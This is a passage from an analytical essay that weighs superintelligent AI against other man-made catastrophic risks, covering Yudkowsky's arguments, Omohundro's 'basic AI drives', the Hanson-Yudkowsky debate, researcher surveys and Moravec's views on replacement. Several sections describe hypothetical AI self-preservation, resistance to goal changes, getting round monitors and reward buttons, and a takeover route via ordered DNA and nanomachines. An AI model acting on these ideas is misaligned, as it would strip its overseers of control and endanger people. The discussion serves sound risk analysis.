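| Self-copying nanomachines | Not unless someone redesigned them | Yes, perhaps over days | Yes | Yes, as grey goo |
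| Particle accelerators | No | Yes, if vacuum decay began | Yes | Yes, and only through error |
| Superintelligent machines | Yes | Yes, in Yudkowsky's view | Yes | Yes |

Nanomachines and accelerators match superintelligent machines on three of the four points, so only the ability to get round obstacles is unique to superintelligence. Yudkowsky also claimed that a superintelligent machine with the right goals could help remove nearly every other danger. Of the other hazards, only nanotechnology offers anything similar.

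### Getting round obstacles

Yudkowsky starts from what he calls an "optimization process", a system that steers events towards a narrow range of outcomes. In his example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The visitor can predict the destination but not the turns. If a road is closed, the friend will take another.

Other hazards do not look for ways around safeguards. A warhead stays in its silo until somebody launches it, and a strangelet would convert whatever it touched without seeking out more. People can make these hazards safer by closing off routes to disaster one by one, but a machine cleverer than its guards would look for a route they had missed. Yudkowsky therefore refused to rely on monitoring, the threat of force or a "reward button" held by the programmers, which a smarter machine could take from them. He accepted such precautions as extras, but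 thought the indispensable protection was a machine that did not want to hurt anyone.

He also pointed out that artificial intelligence, unlike a bomb or an accelerator, needs no rare material or large installation. Computers are already in watches, telephones and dishwashers, so only the knowledge of how to build it is missing. He compared this to a world in which cars and ships had run on small lumps of enriched uranium before anyone thought of the chain reaction. Artificial intelligence differs much less in this respect from engineered viruses, which Joy and Rees feared for nearly the same reason.

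Human enemies, such as a government planning a nuclear attack or a terrorist with a virus, can also change their plans to get round a defence, but defenders can expect these enemies to be about as clever as themselves. The argument that artificial intelligence differs in kind therefore applies to machines much cleverer than people. A machine of ordinary human ability would be more like a human enemy.

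In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy and influenced Posner, compared possible defences against these hazards. He wanted a system for quickly developing treatments for an engineered virus, and a shield much like Drexler's against runaway nanomachines. He thought no purely technical defence would work against a hostile artificial intelligence, because a greater intelligence could get round whatever a lesser one devised. He was still far more hopeful than Yudkowsky, because he expected intelligent machines to grow out of many separate projects in an open society and to take on its values.

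### Why almost any goal could lead to conflict

A machine's ability to get round obstacles is dangerous only if its goals conflict with what people need, and Yudkowsky warned against assuming that they would. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that does not mean the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. Likewise, a machine's ability to wipe out humanity does not show that it would choose to.

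Stephen Omohundro, of the company Self-Aware Systems, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that machines with harmless goals may do harm, because some intermediate aims help with almost any goal. These aims include improving oneself, keeping one's goals from being changed, staying in existence and acquiring resources.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a critical blog post, illustrates the argument with chess. Suppose a very capable machine's only goal is to win as many games as possible. It cannot win after it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It would play better with more computers, so it has a reason to get them, along with the money and electricity they require. It also has a reason to stop its programmers from replacing its goal, because it would then win fewer games. If it understood its own situation well enough,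 it could work out from its goal that it should survive and acquire resources, without being given either aim.

The blog post applies this claim to "AIs of the kind we already have", but Omohundro's abstract limits it to "sufficiently advanced" systems. A program that considers only the moves on the board cannot plan to protect its power supply.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise enough to be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis, which is close to Omohundro's point, holds that intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. In 2002 Bostrom had given only the example of a machine that turns the solar system into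 a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. The two theses explain why the danger hardly depends on the goal being a mathematical problem.

Omohundro wrote that the drives would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so engineers may be able to prevent them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two exceptions, a machine whose goal is to use as few resources as possible and one that destroys itself so that a more capable machine with the same goals can take over. The goal of using few resources suggests a remedy, though engineers would still have to specify "as few as possible" correctly.

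A larger gap is that a machine could find resources useful and still have no reason to seize them. People need resources for nearly everything they do, and mostly they work and trade for them, partly because theft provokes others who are strong enough to punish it. A machine no stronger than others might also do better by trading. The argument from goals becomes an argument for extinction only if the machine is so powerful that nobody can punish it. The argument has not won general acceptance since. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, defend the same grim outlook in a recent book, but Lawfare judged that the book's central thesis "remains unproven".

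### The atomic pile and the sudden rise

Yudkowsky's case that one machine might become so powerful rests on how quickly its abilities could grow. Artificial intelligence research had been slow, but he used the first nuclear reactor to explain why that was not reassuring.

In 1942, physicists under Enrico Fermi stacked layers of uranium and graphite in a squash court in Chicago. A chain reaction grows if each fission sets off more than one further fission on average, and dies away if it sets off fewer than one. Fermi calculated that the reaction would start to grow between the fifty-sixth layer and the fifty-seventh. When his team let the pile run, the average was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 it would have halved in about the same time. The pile was controllable only because a few neutrons emerge about ten seconds late on average. Without that delay, a reaction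 with the same average of 1.0006 would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky drew two lessons from the first nuclear chain reaction. The speed of the reaction did not depend on how fast the physicists had worked, so slow research does not imply that a finished machine will improve slowly. And a tiny difference in how many further improvements each improvement makes possible could separate a program that stalls from one that improves itself rapidly, even if its builders had been adding to it at a steady pace.

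The comparison with Fermi's reactor shows that steady work can produce a sudden change, but not that self-improving software has a threshold where this happens. Fermi could predict which layer would make the reactor critical because he had measured how neutrons behave, and nobody had a comparable measurement for software.

Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump. The human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and the prefrontal cortex about six times as large, but humans went "from caves to skyscrapers" in an instant by evolutionary standards. A promising program might also attract $100 million and move to a thousand times as much hardware, or take over computers across the internet. He admitted he could not make a precise calculation, but thought sharp jumps were likely.

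He also thought it prudent to assume sudden rises in intelligence, since a machine designed to remain safe through a sudden rise should remain safe through a slow one. This is a good reason to design for sudden rises, but it isn't evidence that they will happen, so it doesn't support ranking machines above nuclear war.

Plagues and grey goo could also spread explosively, but they would grow only in quantity. A virus with a billion carriers is much the same as it was before, whereas a self-improving machine would also get better at overcoming whatever people did in response.

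### From fast thinking to power over matter

Yudkowsky argued that an artificial intelligence confined to a computer could still find a way to act on the world. He noted that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light, and that nothing in physics prevents a brain from working a million times faster than ours. Such a mind would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds and about 19,500 years' worth in a week, so it would look for a quick way to act. In the route he imagined, it designs proteins, orders the DNA for them from commercial laboratories, and persuades or pays someone to mix what arrives, producing a crude nanomachine that builds better ones. He presented this as one guess and added that a cleverer mind would probably find something better.

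In the scenario, artificial intelligence, which Bostrom ranked fourth in 2002, uses nanotechnology, which he ranked first. This makes the scenario weaker as a separate argument, because anyone who doubted that molecular nanotechnology was possible also had reason to doubt the speed of the takeover. Yudkowsky thought there might be other ways to take over, but he described none in the same detail.

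He also thought that nanotechnology would make the danger from artificial intelligence worse. Even if governments developed nanotechnology safely and prevented every accident and attack, it would still supply enormously powerful computers. Somebody could then use them to build an intelligent machine by brute force, without understanding it well enough to make it safe.

### Only one attempt

If the first machine past the threshold could wipe out humanity, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. People have been able to learn from the other man-made hazards that existed in 2008. Governments had more than sixty years of false alarms and crises in which to improve their control of nuclear weapons, and doctors study each epidemic before the next one.

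Particle accelerators are the hazard most like artificial intelligence in this respect, since a strangelet or vacuum decay would also allow no second attempt. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who wrote the chapter after Yudkowsky's in the volume by Bostrom and Cirkovic, explained why he still worried more about nuclear weapons and the climate. Two protons colliding in CERN's Large Hadron Collider have less energy than a dried pea gains by falling one centimetre, so a disaster would need a hidden instability that let this tiny disturbance grow. Wilczek thought nuclear weapons should "give pause", because they exploit an instability that nobody suspected fifty years before their invention. But physicists can examine each proposed instability. Tiny black holes, for instance, should evaporate within about a billionth of a billionth of a second, before they could swallow more than a few atoms.

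Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion is another proposed instability, which he likened to a pen balanced on its tip. No available theory could rule it out the way Wilczek's calculations ruled out black holes.

Having only one attempt also changes what people can do about the danger. Nuclear disarmament requires every nuclear power to agree, but if the first superintelligent machine would settle the outcome, one careful project might be enough. That project would have to succeed on its first try and before any careless rival. Yudkowsky considered a worse possibility, in which any single machine could destroy humanity and no friendly machine could prevent people from building more. Disaster would then eventually happen. He thought this scenario unlikely.

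### Mistakes that pass every test

All the hazards could lead to disaster by mistake. A faulty computer display could start a nuclear war, and a virus could escape from a careful laboratory. Yudkowsky described a kind of mistake that is harder to notice.

He told a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about American army researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It classified every test photograph correctly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

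He applied this to a proposal by Bill Hibbard, who in 2001 suggested building machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language and treat it as their goal. While such a machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing things people like. Once it is powerful, it might cover the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces, if its learned category happened to include them. It would have passed every test until its makers could no longer change it. With a vial of smallpox, by contrast, everyone in the laboratory knows from the start that it is dangerous.

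Hibbard objected that the tank story does not apply to reinforcement learning in general, where a system learns from rewards. In his design, people would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness by expressing agreement. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, replied that he had singled Hibbard out because Hibbard had published the remark, while other researchers had made similar mistakes. Continued correction meets the complaint that training ends too early, but the problem of the reward button remains, since it might be easier for a machine that values signs of approval to change the people than to please them.

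A machine could also do exactly what its makers intended and still cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who builds in a favourite political system, such as communism, believing it will make people happy. Because the programmer has specified the policy instead of the happiness it was meant to produce, the machine would keep pursuing the policy even if it turned out badly. He pointed out that the first communists had mostly been idealists, and that people who cause huge catastrophes need not be evil or unusually stupid.

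### Hanson's case against a sudden rise

In a blog debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, challenged the idea of a sudden rise in AI capability. MIRI published the exchange as Hanson and Yudkowsky's (2013) *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for the sudden rise.

Hanson thought machines might one day make the whole economy double in weeks or months, but he objected to the idea that one small project could leave everyone else behind. He argued that past growth came from many modest innovations by different people, who copied, bought and sold them. In his view, much of what makes a system capable is a large stock of particular knowledge, which no single insight can replace. A project with a slightly better program would still need what others knew, and its rivals would soon acquire its improvements.

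Yudkowsky answered that economic history is a poor guide, because the human brain stayed essentially the same throughout it. People accumulated knowledge but could not redesign their own brains the way a machine could redesign itself. He also thought the leap from the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to civilisation showed that a modest change in brain design can have enormous effects. But that example also fits Hanson's reading, since humans may have pulled ahead mainly because language allowed them to share and store what each person learned.

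Neither man could settle the matter with data, but the comparison with other hazards depends on it more than on any other point. Yudkowsky himself wrote that if no single machine could do catastrophic damage, most developers would want safe machines, they could learn from one another's failures, and laws could punish the careless. He compared this to civilisation before nuclear and biological weapons, when individual wrongdoers could do harm but not endanger the world. If Hanson was right, the harm from a faulty machine would resemble that of an ordinary industrial accident or crime, and Yudkowsky's reason for putting artificial intelligence above nuclear war would largely disappear. Many machines with bad goals might still displace humanity together, but people would have time to see it happening.

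### The charge of treating machines as people

To critics, a machine that wants power and resists its makers sounds like a human villain. Yudkowsky agreed that people mistakenly attribute human traits to machines, and thought this very hard to avoid. In an experiment by Barrett and Keil, people said they believed God could be in many places at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described him doing one thing at a time. People who read similar stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp made the same error, though less often.

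Yudkowsky held that his argument does not depend on machines having human feelings. The machine in his chapter, like Bostrom's calculating machine, needs no hostility to be dangerous, because "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". He held that two artificial minds might have less in common than a person and a petunia. That variety also weakens any confidence that a machine would be kind, or would understand an instruction as a person would. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) points out that some resemblance can be expected because human beings will write the programs. Yudkowsky's stories of the tanks and the smiling faces are a reply to this point, since they illustrate how programmers may not get the goal they had in mind.

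This reply leaves a subtler version of the charge unanswered. The idea of an agent that pursues one stable goal with whatever resources it can get comes from economists' models of rational people. Yudkowsky's broader concept of an optimization process includes natural selection, which produces very effective designs but does not resist interference. The drives that Omohundro described would appear only in systems that also represent the world, themselves and their own future. In 2008 he predicted that advanced machines would do this, because modelling their own operation would help them improve it, but nobody had yet built such machines.

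### Pathogens that spread and adapt

A further objection is that pathogens already share much of what makes artificial intelligence seem special. They reproduce without human help and evolve in response to countermeasures. Bacteria, for example, have become resistant to many antibiotics.

Natural selection, though, has no foresight. Yudkowsky described it as a blind, incremental process that keeps or loses random mutations. A resistant strain spreads after doctors begin to use a drug, and only if a suitable mutation occurs. A virus cannot learn that scientists are working on a vaccine and attack the factory before production starts. Selection also does not aim to kill people. It favours whichever strain leaves the most copies, and a strain that kills its hosts too quickly may leave fewer.

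A person can plan an attack with an engineered pathogen, choosing its properties and when and where to release it. Rees's lone fanatic could prepare several strains, or wait until a vaccine had failed. But the planning would be limited by that person's abilities, and after the release the virus would mutate at random while doctors around the world worked against it.

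## Whether distance in time justified a low rank

A reader could accept all of Yudkowsky's claims about superintelligent machines and still rank them below plague and nuclear war, because no such machine existed and nobody knew when one would. Rees put engineered disease first partly for this reason, and Posner treated machines as a concern for later decades. Distance in time is a serious consideration, but writers often mix it with three others that support different conclusions.

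### Four reasons for a low rank

A low rank can mean that a hazard is unlikely or only that it can wait.

| Reason | Does it support a low probability? | Does it support a low priority? |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is far off | Yes, for a period that ends before it arrives | Yes, if preparation can wait |
| Nothing useful can be done yet | No | Yes, until something can be done |
| Nobody can give a probability | No | No |
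| The subject sounds like science fiction | Hardly at all | No |

If superintelligent machines cannot exist before 2060, they cannot cause a disaster before then. The delay reduces the risk after 2060 much less, although it would give people longer to find safeguards, and some other catastrophe might end civilisation before anyone built the machines.

The belief that nothing useful can be done yet about a hazard bears only on its priority, not its likelihood. How long research on safeguards can wait depends on how long it would take. If safeguards need thirty years of research and the machines will arrive in exactly fifty, the research can start in twenty years without any loss. But if there is an even chance that the machines will arrive in less than fifty years, research that starts in twenty has an even chance of finishing too late.

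The lack of a probability leaves open whether the hazard is large or small. Researchers can try to fill this gap by questioning specialists. Parson mentions a 1995 experiment in which a dozen eminent climate scientists anonymously gave estimates of the kind that official assessments had avoided. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, adapted a questionnaire written for climate scientists and put it to artificial intelligence researchers. Posner could have commissioned a similar survey in 2004, though the answers would still have been opinions.

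Parson's review shows that appearing in science fiction does little to separate the hazards Posner analysed from those he dropped. Posner wrote as fondly about Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* as about *The Matrix*. Parson describes the novel as set after a climate catastrophe, yet Posner kept climate change in his analysis. Parson also compared strangelets to "Ice-9", a form of water in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that turns ordinary water into more of itself. Novelists write about real dangers as well as imaginary ones, so a novel about a hazard is very weak evidence either way.

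Rees wrote in 2015 that some people thought the best-known scenarios for artificial intelligence "too futuristic to be worth worrying about". "Futuristic" may mean distant, far-fetched, or both. A forecast of when such machines will arrive could change the minds of people who think the scenarios are distant, but people who think they are far-fetched would need an argument about how the machines would behave.

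### How the period changes the ranking

The table gives the chance that each of two invented hazards, taken separately, causes at least one disaster. The old hazard has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing one. The new hazard cannot cause one for fifty years, but after that it has a 0.2 per cent chance each year.

| Period considered | Old hazard | New hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2 per cent | 0 |
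| 50 years | 5 per cent | 0 |
| 100 years | 9.5 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| 500 years | 39 per cent | 59 per cent |

An author who allowed a 5 per cent chance that the new hazard is already possible would give it a 0.2 per cent risk over 20 years and still rank it near the bottom of a short-term list. Over 500 years, the same author would rank it first. Two authors who agree on everything except the period can therefore publish opposite rankings.

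The result is different if the new hazard is dangerous only once, when it arrives. Suppose it has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster in the fiftieth year and none before or after. It ranks first on a list covering 100 years, but the old hazard, whose risk keeps accumulating, overtakes it after about 160 years. Yudkowsky's claim that people would have only one attempt makes superintelligence look like this second case. He also thought that a machine with the right goals could remove most other dangers. If he was right, the old hazard's risk would also stop accumulating in the fiftieth year and would never catch up.

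The catalogues covered long periods. Rees and Posner considered the twenty-first century, Bostrom spoke of a couple of centuries or less, and Leslie looked five centuries ahead. Posner thought that robots with human intelligence might be only decades away, which would put the hazard well within his period. That distance could justify postponing the analysis, but not thinking a disaster this century improbable.

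A hazard that is distant in time does not automatically rank below the ones Parson did analyse. He puts the interval between ten-kilometre asteroid impacts at 50 to 100 million years, or a chance of one or two in a million per century. If superintelligent machines had only a 1 per cent chance of arriving in the century, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity once they arrived, they would still be at least five times as likely as an asteroid to end humanity.

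### Dates from Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil

A writer in 1996 or 2003 who wanted to know when advanced AI would arrive had mostly enthusiasts' forecasts to rely on. Vinge wrote in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would come within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. Fixed dates made his forecast possible to disprove, unlike a prediction of "thirty years from now" that people keep repeating.

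Vinge and Moravec both relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Moravec extrapolated from the work done by the retina and from Deep Blue's chess matches against Garry Kasparov to estimate the brain's computing power at about 100 trillion operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 could do about ten times as many. By his estimate, the hardware was therefore already sufficient when the Oxford volume appeared, but nobody knew how to write the program. Hardware trends can help predict when computers will be powerful enough, but not when the other obstacles will be overcome.

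Kurzweil's dates were equally precise. In July 2006 he argued that within 25 years machines would be able to pass the Turing test, which requires a computer to converse well enough to be taken for a person. He put the "singularity", his term for the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life, in 2045. The Kurzweil Library's *The Future of Machine Intelligence* (2009) corrected an article that had given the date as 2047, and reported that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had projected 2040. A two-year correction to a forecast almost four decades ahead suggests a precision that the evidence could not support.

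None of these men claimed to speak for researchers in general, but in 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie had polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reproduces his figures for when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. One per cent chose ten years, 17 per cent twenty, 19 per cent fifty and 25 per cent more than fifty, which adds up to only 62 per cent. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it "substantial". More than twenty years before Leslie's book, many specialists thought human-level AI was distant or its danger small, but neither view was unanimous.

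### Polls of researchers, 2006 to 2011

Nobody seems to have polled researchers on this scale again until the 2006 Dartmouth conference, which marked fifty years since the field's founding workshop. Two smaller polls followed.

| Poll | Answers | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, 2006 | 123 | Simulating learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 41 per cent "more than 50 years", 41 per cent "never" |
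| Conference on artificial general intelligence, Washington, 2009 | 21 | Passing the Turing test | Median dates of 2020, 2040 and 2075 for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance |
| Oxford, 2011 | 35 | Substituting for people in virtually all cognitive tasks | Median dates of 2028, 2050 and 2150 for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance |

Only 23 of the 123 people who voted at Dartmouth chose a date within fifty years. The median answer was "more than 50 years", which meant after 2056. Müller, who was there, and Bostrom report that the conference brought together many prominent researchers, including every living participant in the original workshop. But *AI@50 Survey*, published by AI Impacts, a group that collects such forecasts, reports Muehlhauser's doubts that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have taken "every other aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness.

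Answers to another question from the same day suggest that the wording mattered a great deal. Asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough for a machine to simulate human thought, only 14 per cent of voters said never, and 46 per cent chose a date within fifty years. Slightly fewer people voted on this question, but that cannot explain so large a difference.

The 2009 poll has the opposite problem. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* says that attendees were probably "highly selected for being optimistic" about the date, since they had come to a conference on building general intelligence. Six of the 21 respondents were doctoral students and one was a patent attorney. Müller and Bostrom add that the poll was not anonymous. The median date by which respondents gave an even chance of success also depended on the milestone. It was 2030 for a machine that could pass a third-grade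 school exam and 2045 for one that could do research worthy of a Nobel prize.

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) wrote in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* that the results of their 2009 poll broadly agreed with those from Dartmouth and from a 2007 online survey with 888 responses. They took all three to suggest that significant numbers of informed people thought human-level machines were likely around the middle of the century. This is a fair description of the online survey but a generous reading of the Dartmouth vote, in which four in five people said it would take more than fifty years or never happen.

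The Oxford poll had a response rate of about 41 per cent. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, wrote that they had polled "an already self-selected group" and that readers should treat the results very cautiously. Only 8 of the respondents worked in artificial intelligence and robotics, and 6 were philosophers. Two thought human-level machines impossible. Estimates of when such machines would have an even chance of existing ranged from 2030 to 3050, with half between 2040 and 2080. The respondents were also quite uncertain about a much nearer event, giving a median chance of 64.5 per cent that IBM's Watson would win its television quiz a month later.

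Sceptics may also be less likely to answer such questionnaires. When Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of the field, refused to take part because he thought the questions were biased. To check whether non-respondents would have given later dates, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them for answers. Only three replied, and their answers did not support that worry, but three are too few to settle the matter. Müller and Bostrom also warned that forecasts tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made.

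All three polls came too late for Leslie, Rees, Posner or Bostrom's 2002 paper to use. The evidence they had gave no good reason to be confident either that machines would arrive by 2030 or that they would not arrive before 2100. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion of Bostrom's later book, lists a 2005 survey by Bainbridge with a median of 2085, which is still within the century.

### Nanotechnology was remote too

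Distance in time was not enough to put a hazard low. Nobody had built a nanotechnological assembler, and Leslie thought grey goo was two or three centuries away, yet Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list of sudden extinctions, three places above badly programmed superintelligence. Rees also mentions runaway nanomachines before superintelligent computers in his prologue, though the order there may mean nothing.

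A writer could avoid the inconsistency by expecting nanotechnology to arrive first. Joy expected this, though by only about a decade, and Drexler had at least described how an assembler might work, whereas nobody had a comparable design for a mind. Bostrom did not use this argument, and he left open which technology would come first. The reason he gave for fearing nanotechnology was that a weapon would be easier to build than a defence, which does not depend on when the technology arrives.

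Leslie and Posner treated distance in time more consistently. Leslie expected danger from computers before grey goo. Posner's selection may have other faults, but he set both technologies aside because he thought they were decades away.

### Forecasts in 2026

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters, people with the strongest forecasting records, about "artificial general intelligence". It defined this as a system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens,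 the experts' median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065.

The fastest forecasts give much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow the work down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather use only automated researchers than the best human team without any AI. In August, the member of the group who expected it soonest had given only an even chance of reaching it before 2029. This milestone is narrower than the institute's, so the forecasts differ somewhat less than their dates suggest.

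They moved because METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. That estimate is hard to check because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important data as proprietary. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from workplace data at OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both predicted slower progress than occurred. This is a reason to suspect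 that the institute's dates are too late, though it doesn't show that 2027 is correct.

Even on the slower of the two forecasts, such machines will more likely than not arrive within the century Rees and Posner considered. If that forecast is roughly right, distance in time could not have justified a low probability for the whole century. Distance could still have justified attending to disease first in 2003, when the nearest credible dates for such machines were decades away and a dangerous virus might have been much closer.

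The forecasts of 2026 rest on measurements of systems that did not exist in 2003, so they do not show that a writer then reasoned badly. The arrival of intelligent machines is also not in itself a disaster. An early arrival would not refute even the cautious polls, since the median respondent at Oxford in 2011 gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2028. No arrival date could contradict Rees, who wrote in 2003 only that such machines might threaten people "one day".

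## Whether replacement by intelligent machines counted as a catastrophe

People who expect intelligent machines to replace humanity can still disagree about whether that would be a disaster. Leslie listed it as a danger, while some of the researchers he was writing about looked forward to it. Hardly anyone looked forward to nuclear war or grey goo. This disagreement affects the place of artificial intelligence in a catalogue, because a writer who thinks replacement is acceptable has no reason to list it.

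### Moravec's "mind children"

Hans Moravec, whose account of robots outcompeting people had alarmed Joy, was the best-known writer to welcome replacement. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described a "postbiological" future in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" had taken its place, and he denied that this meant oblivion. In *Robot* (1999), he called intelligent machines "children of our minds" because they would grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values. He expected people to want such children to outdo them.

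Charles Platt interviewed Hans Moravec for *Wired* in 1995. Platt's article, *Superhumanism*, reports that Moravec expected robots to do every job better than people by about 2040. Governments would tax the robot-run companies and pay everyone a pension from birth. The companies would move some of their work into space, where minerals are plentiful and there are no regulators to interfere. If a company went out of business, its machines in space would have no supervisor. They would compete with one another, grow far cleverer than the machines on Earth and eventually want the planet for themselves. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

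He gave Platt several reasons for not calling this a demise. Robots would continue humanity, and would no more make it extinct than a new generation of children makes its parents extinct. They would be curious about their origins and could easily recreate past people in simulations. Humanity could not last forever in its present form anyway, because a change in the climate or the sun, a disease or a comet would eventually end it. And nobody would impose the change, since people would choose to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that seems to understand them.

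The argument from choice might apply to buying each robot, but it does not cover the end of Moravec's own story, in which ownerless machines from space take over without anyone choosing it. When Platt asked about people who did not want this kind of progress, Moravec first answered that they would get used to it. The argument from survival is stronger, but it gives no reason to hurry, because asteroids large enough to end humanity strike so rarely that people could take a very long time to decide what should succeed them.

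Moravec also thought the stage before any takeover would be comfortable. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told Blair that he saw no alternative to human "retirement" and that the trick was to handle it gracefully. According to The Futurist (1999), he thought retired humans might have the status of pets or of animals in a nature preserve. Posner listed a similar fate, life in a zoo, alongside death and enslavement.

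Torres (2023), a philosopher who studies the ethics of extinction, interprets Moravec as believing that the end of *Homo sapiens* would be a great tragedy unless machines took over, in which case it would be very good. On this reading, Moravec had as much reason as Leslie to fear nuclear war or a plague, since either could kill people before they had built the machines that would succeed them.

Moravec told Platt that his projection was at least 50 per cent probable, though it is unclear whether that figure included the end of humanity or only the loss of jobs. If it included both, anyone who accepted the forecast but thought the outcome terrible would have to rank machines above every other hazard. Leslie's estimate for all causes of extinction combined was lower, even over five centuries.

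### Kurzweil's merger

Ray Kurzweil hoped that people would join the machines. According to *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019), he and Moravec both believed that computers would reach and then far surpass human intelligence, and that people would be able to match them only by merging with them. Kurzweil expected the resulting civilisation to spread through space until the universe was "waking up".

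The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (2003), a hostile essay by Charles Rubin, describes how people would become machines. They would live in ever closer contact with machine intelligence until engineers could scan a person's brain and reproduce its circuits in hardware and software, with backup copies in case of accident. Kurzweil wrote that "we will be software". In his terms nobody would be replaced, because the same people would continue to exist as machines.

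Whether replacement by intelligent machines counts as a catastrophe depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Moravec held that a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, whatever material carries it. At school he had asked a classmate to imagine replacing someone's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and to say when the person stopped being human, a question with no obvious answer.

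Rubin replied that even if the merger were gradual, no "us" would be left. A mind that thought far faster, forgot nothing and had different senses might be as remote from the human it came from as an adult is from the baby he cannot remember being. It could also redesign itself and discard whatever it no longer valued, including the desires that had made immortality attractive. But people do not think of growing up as dying, so the comparison with a baby does not show that merger would be a loss.

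Moravec conceded much of this. In a passage that Rubin quotes, he wrote that uploaded people would have to keep replacing parts of themselves to keep up with competitors, until each was "a completely changed being". He thought the main benefit of transferring a mind was to spare people's feelings for a while. On his account, merging with machines only delays the loss of the individual, whereas Kurzweil's argument depended on the person surviving.

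### Leslie's objection about consciousness

Leslie doubted that computers would ever be conscious, so he wrote that "bad philosophy" might lie behind the hope that happier machines would succeed humans. Without consciousness, machines could not be happy and their lives would not be worth living, so a galaxy full of brilliant ones would be worth no more than an empty one.

The objection is to the supposed benefit of replacement. It leaves open whether people should resist being replaced by conscious machines, and Leslie did not claim to know that the machines would not be conscious.

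Platt reports that Moravec sidestepped the problem of machine consciousness. Moravec said that engineers could program a robot to act as if it were conscious and to say that it was, and he asked how anyone could then prove otherwise. People judge one another's consciousness from behaviour, but they also know that other people have brains like their own. A machine's claim to be conscious is poor evidence if engineers programmed it to say so, because it would make the claim whether or not it was conscious. Moravec's argument about replacing neurons is better, but it applies only to machines that copy a human brain, and the ownerless machines in his story do not.

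Leslie also attacked philosophers who thought the extinction of all intelligent life would be no tragedy. Many of them, he wrote, saw ethics as only a way of reducing conflict between whatever people happen to exist. On their view, someone who never exists cannot have a right to be born, so preventing future generations through extinction would wrong nobody. Moravec held nearly the opposite view, that a great deal depended on what came after humanity.

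Leslie counted such doctrines as a threat to survival in themselves, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". In his 1999 abstract, he again listed both the replacement of humans by computers, "as some people think would be desirable", and the arguments of philosophers who see no duty to keep the human race going. Beliefs can be hazardous because they may lead people to cause a disaster on purpose or do nothing to prevent one. Leslie did not name the expert working towards total replacement, but the description fits Moravec.

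### Posner's near-gods

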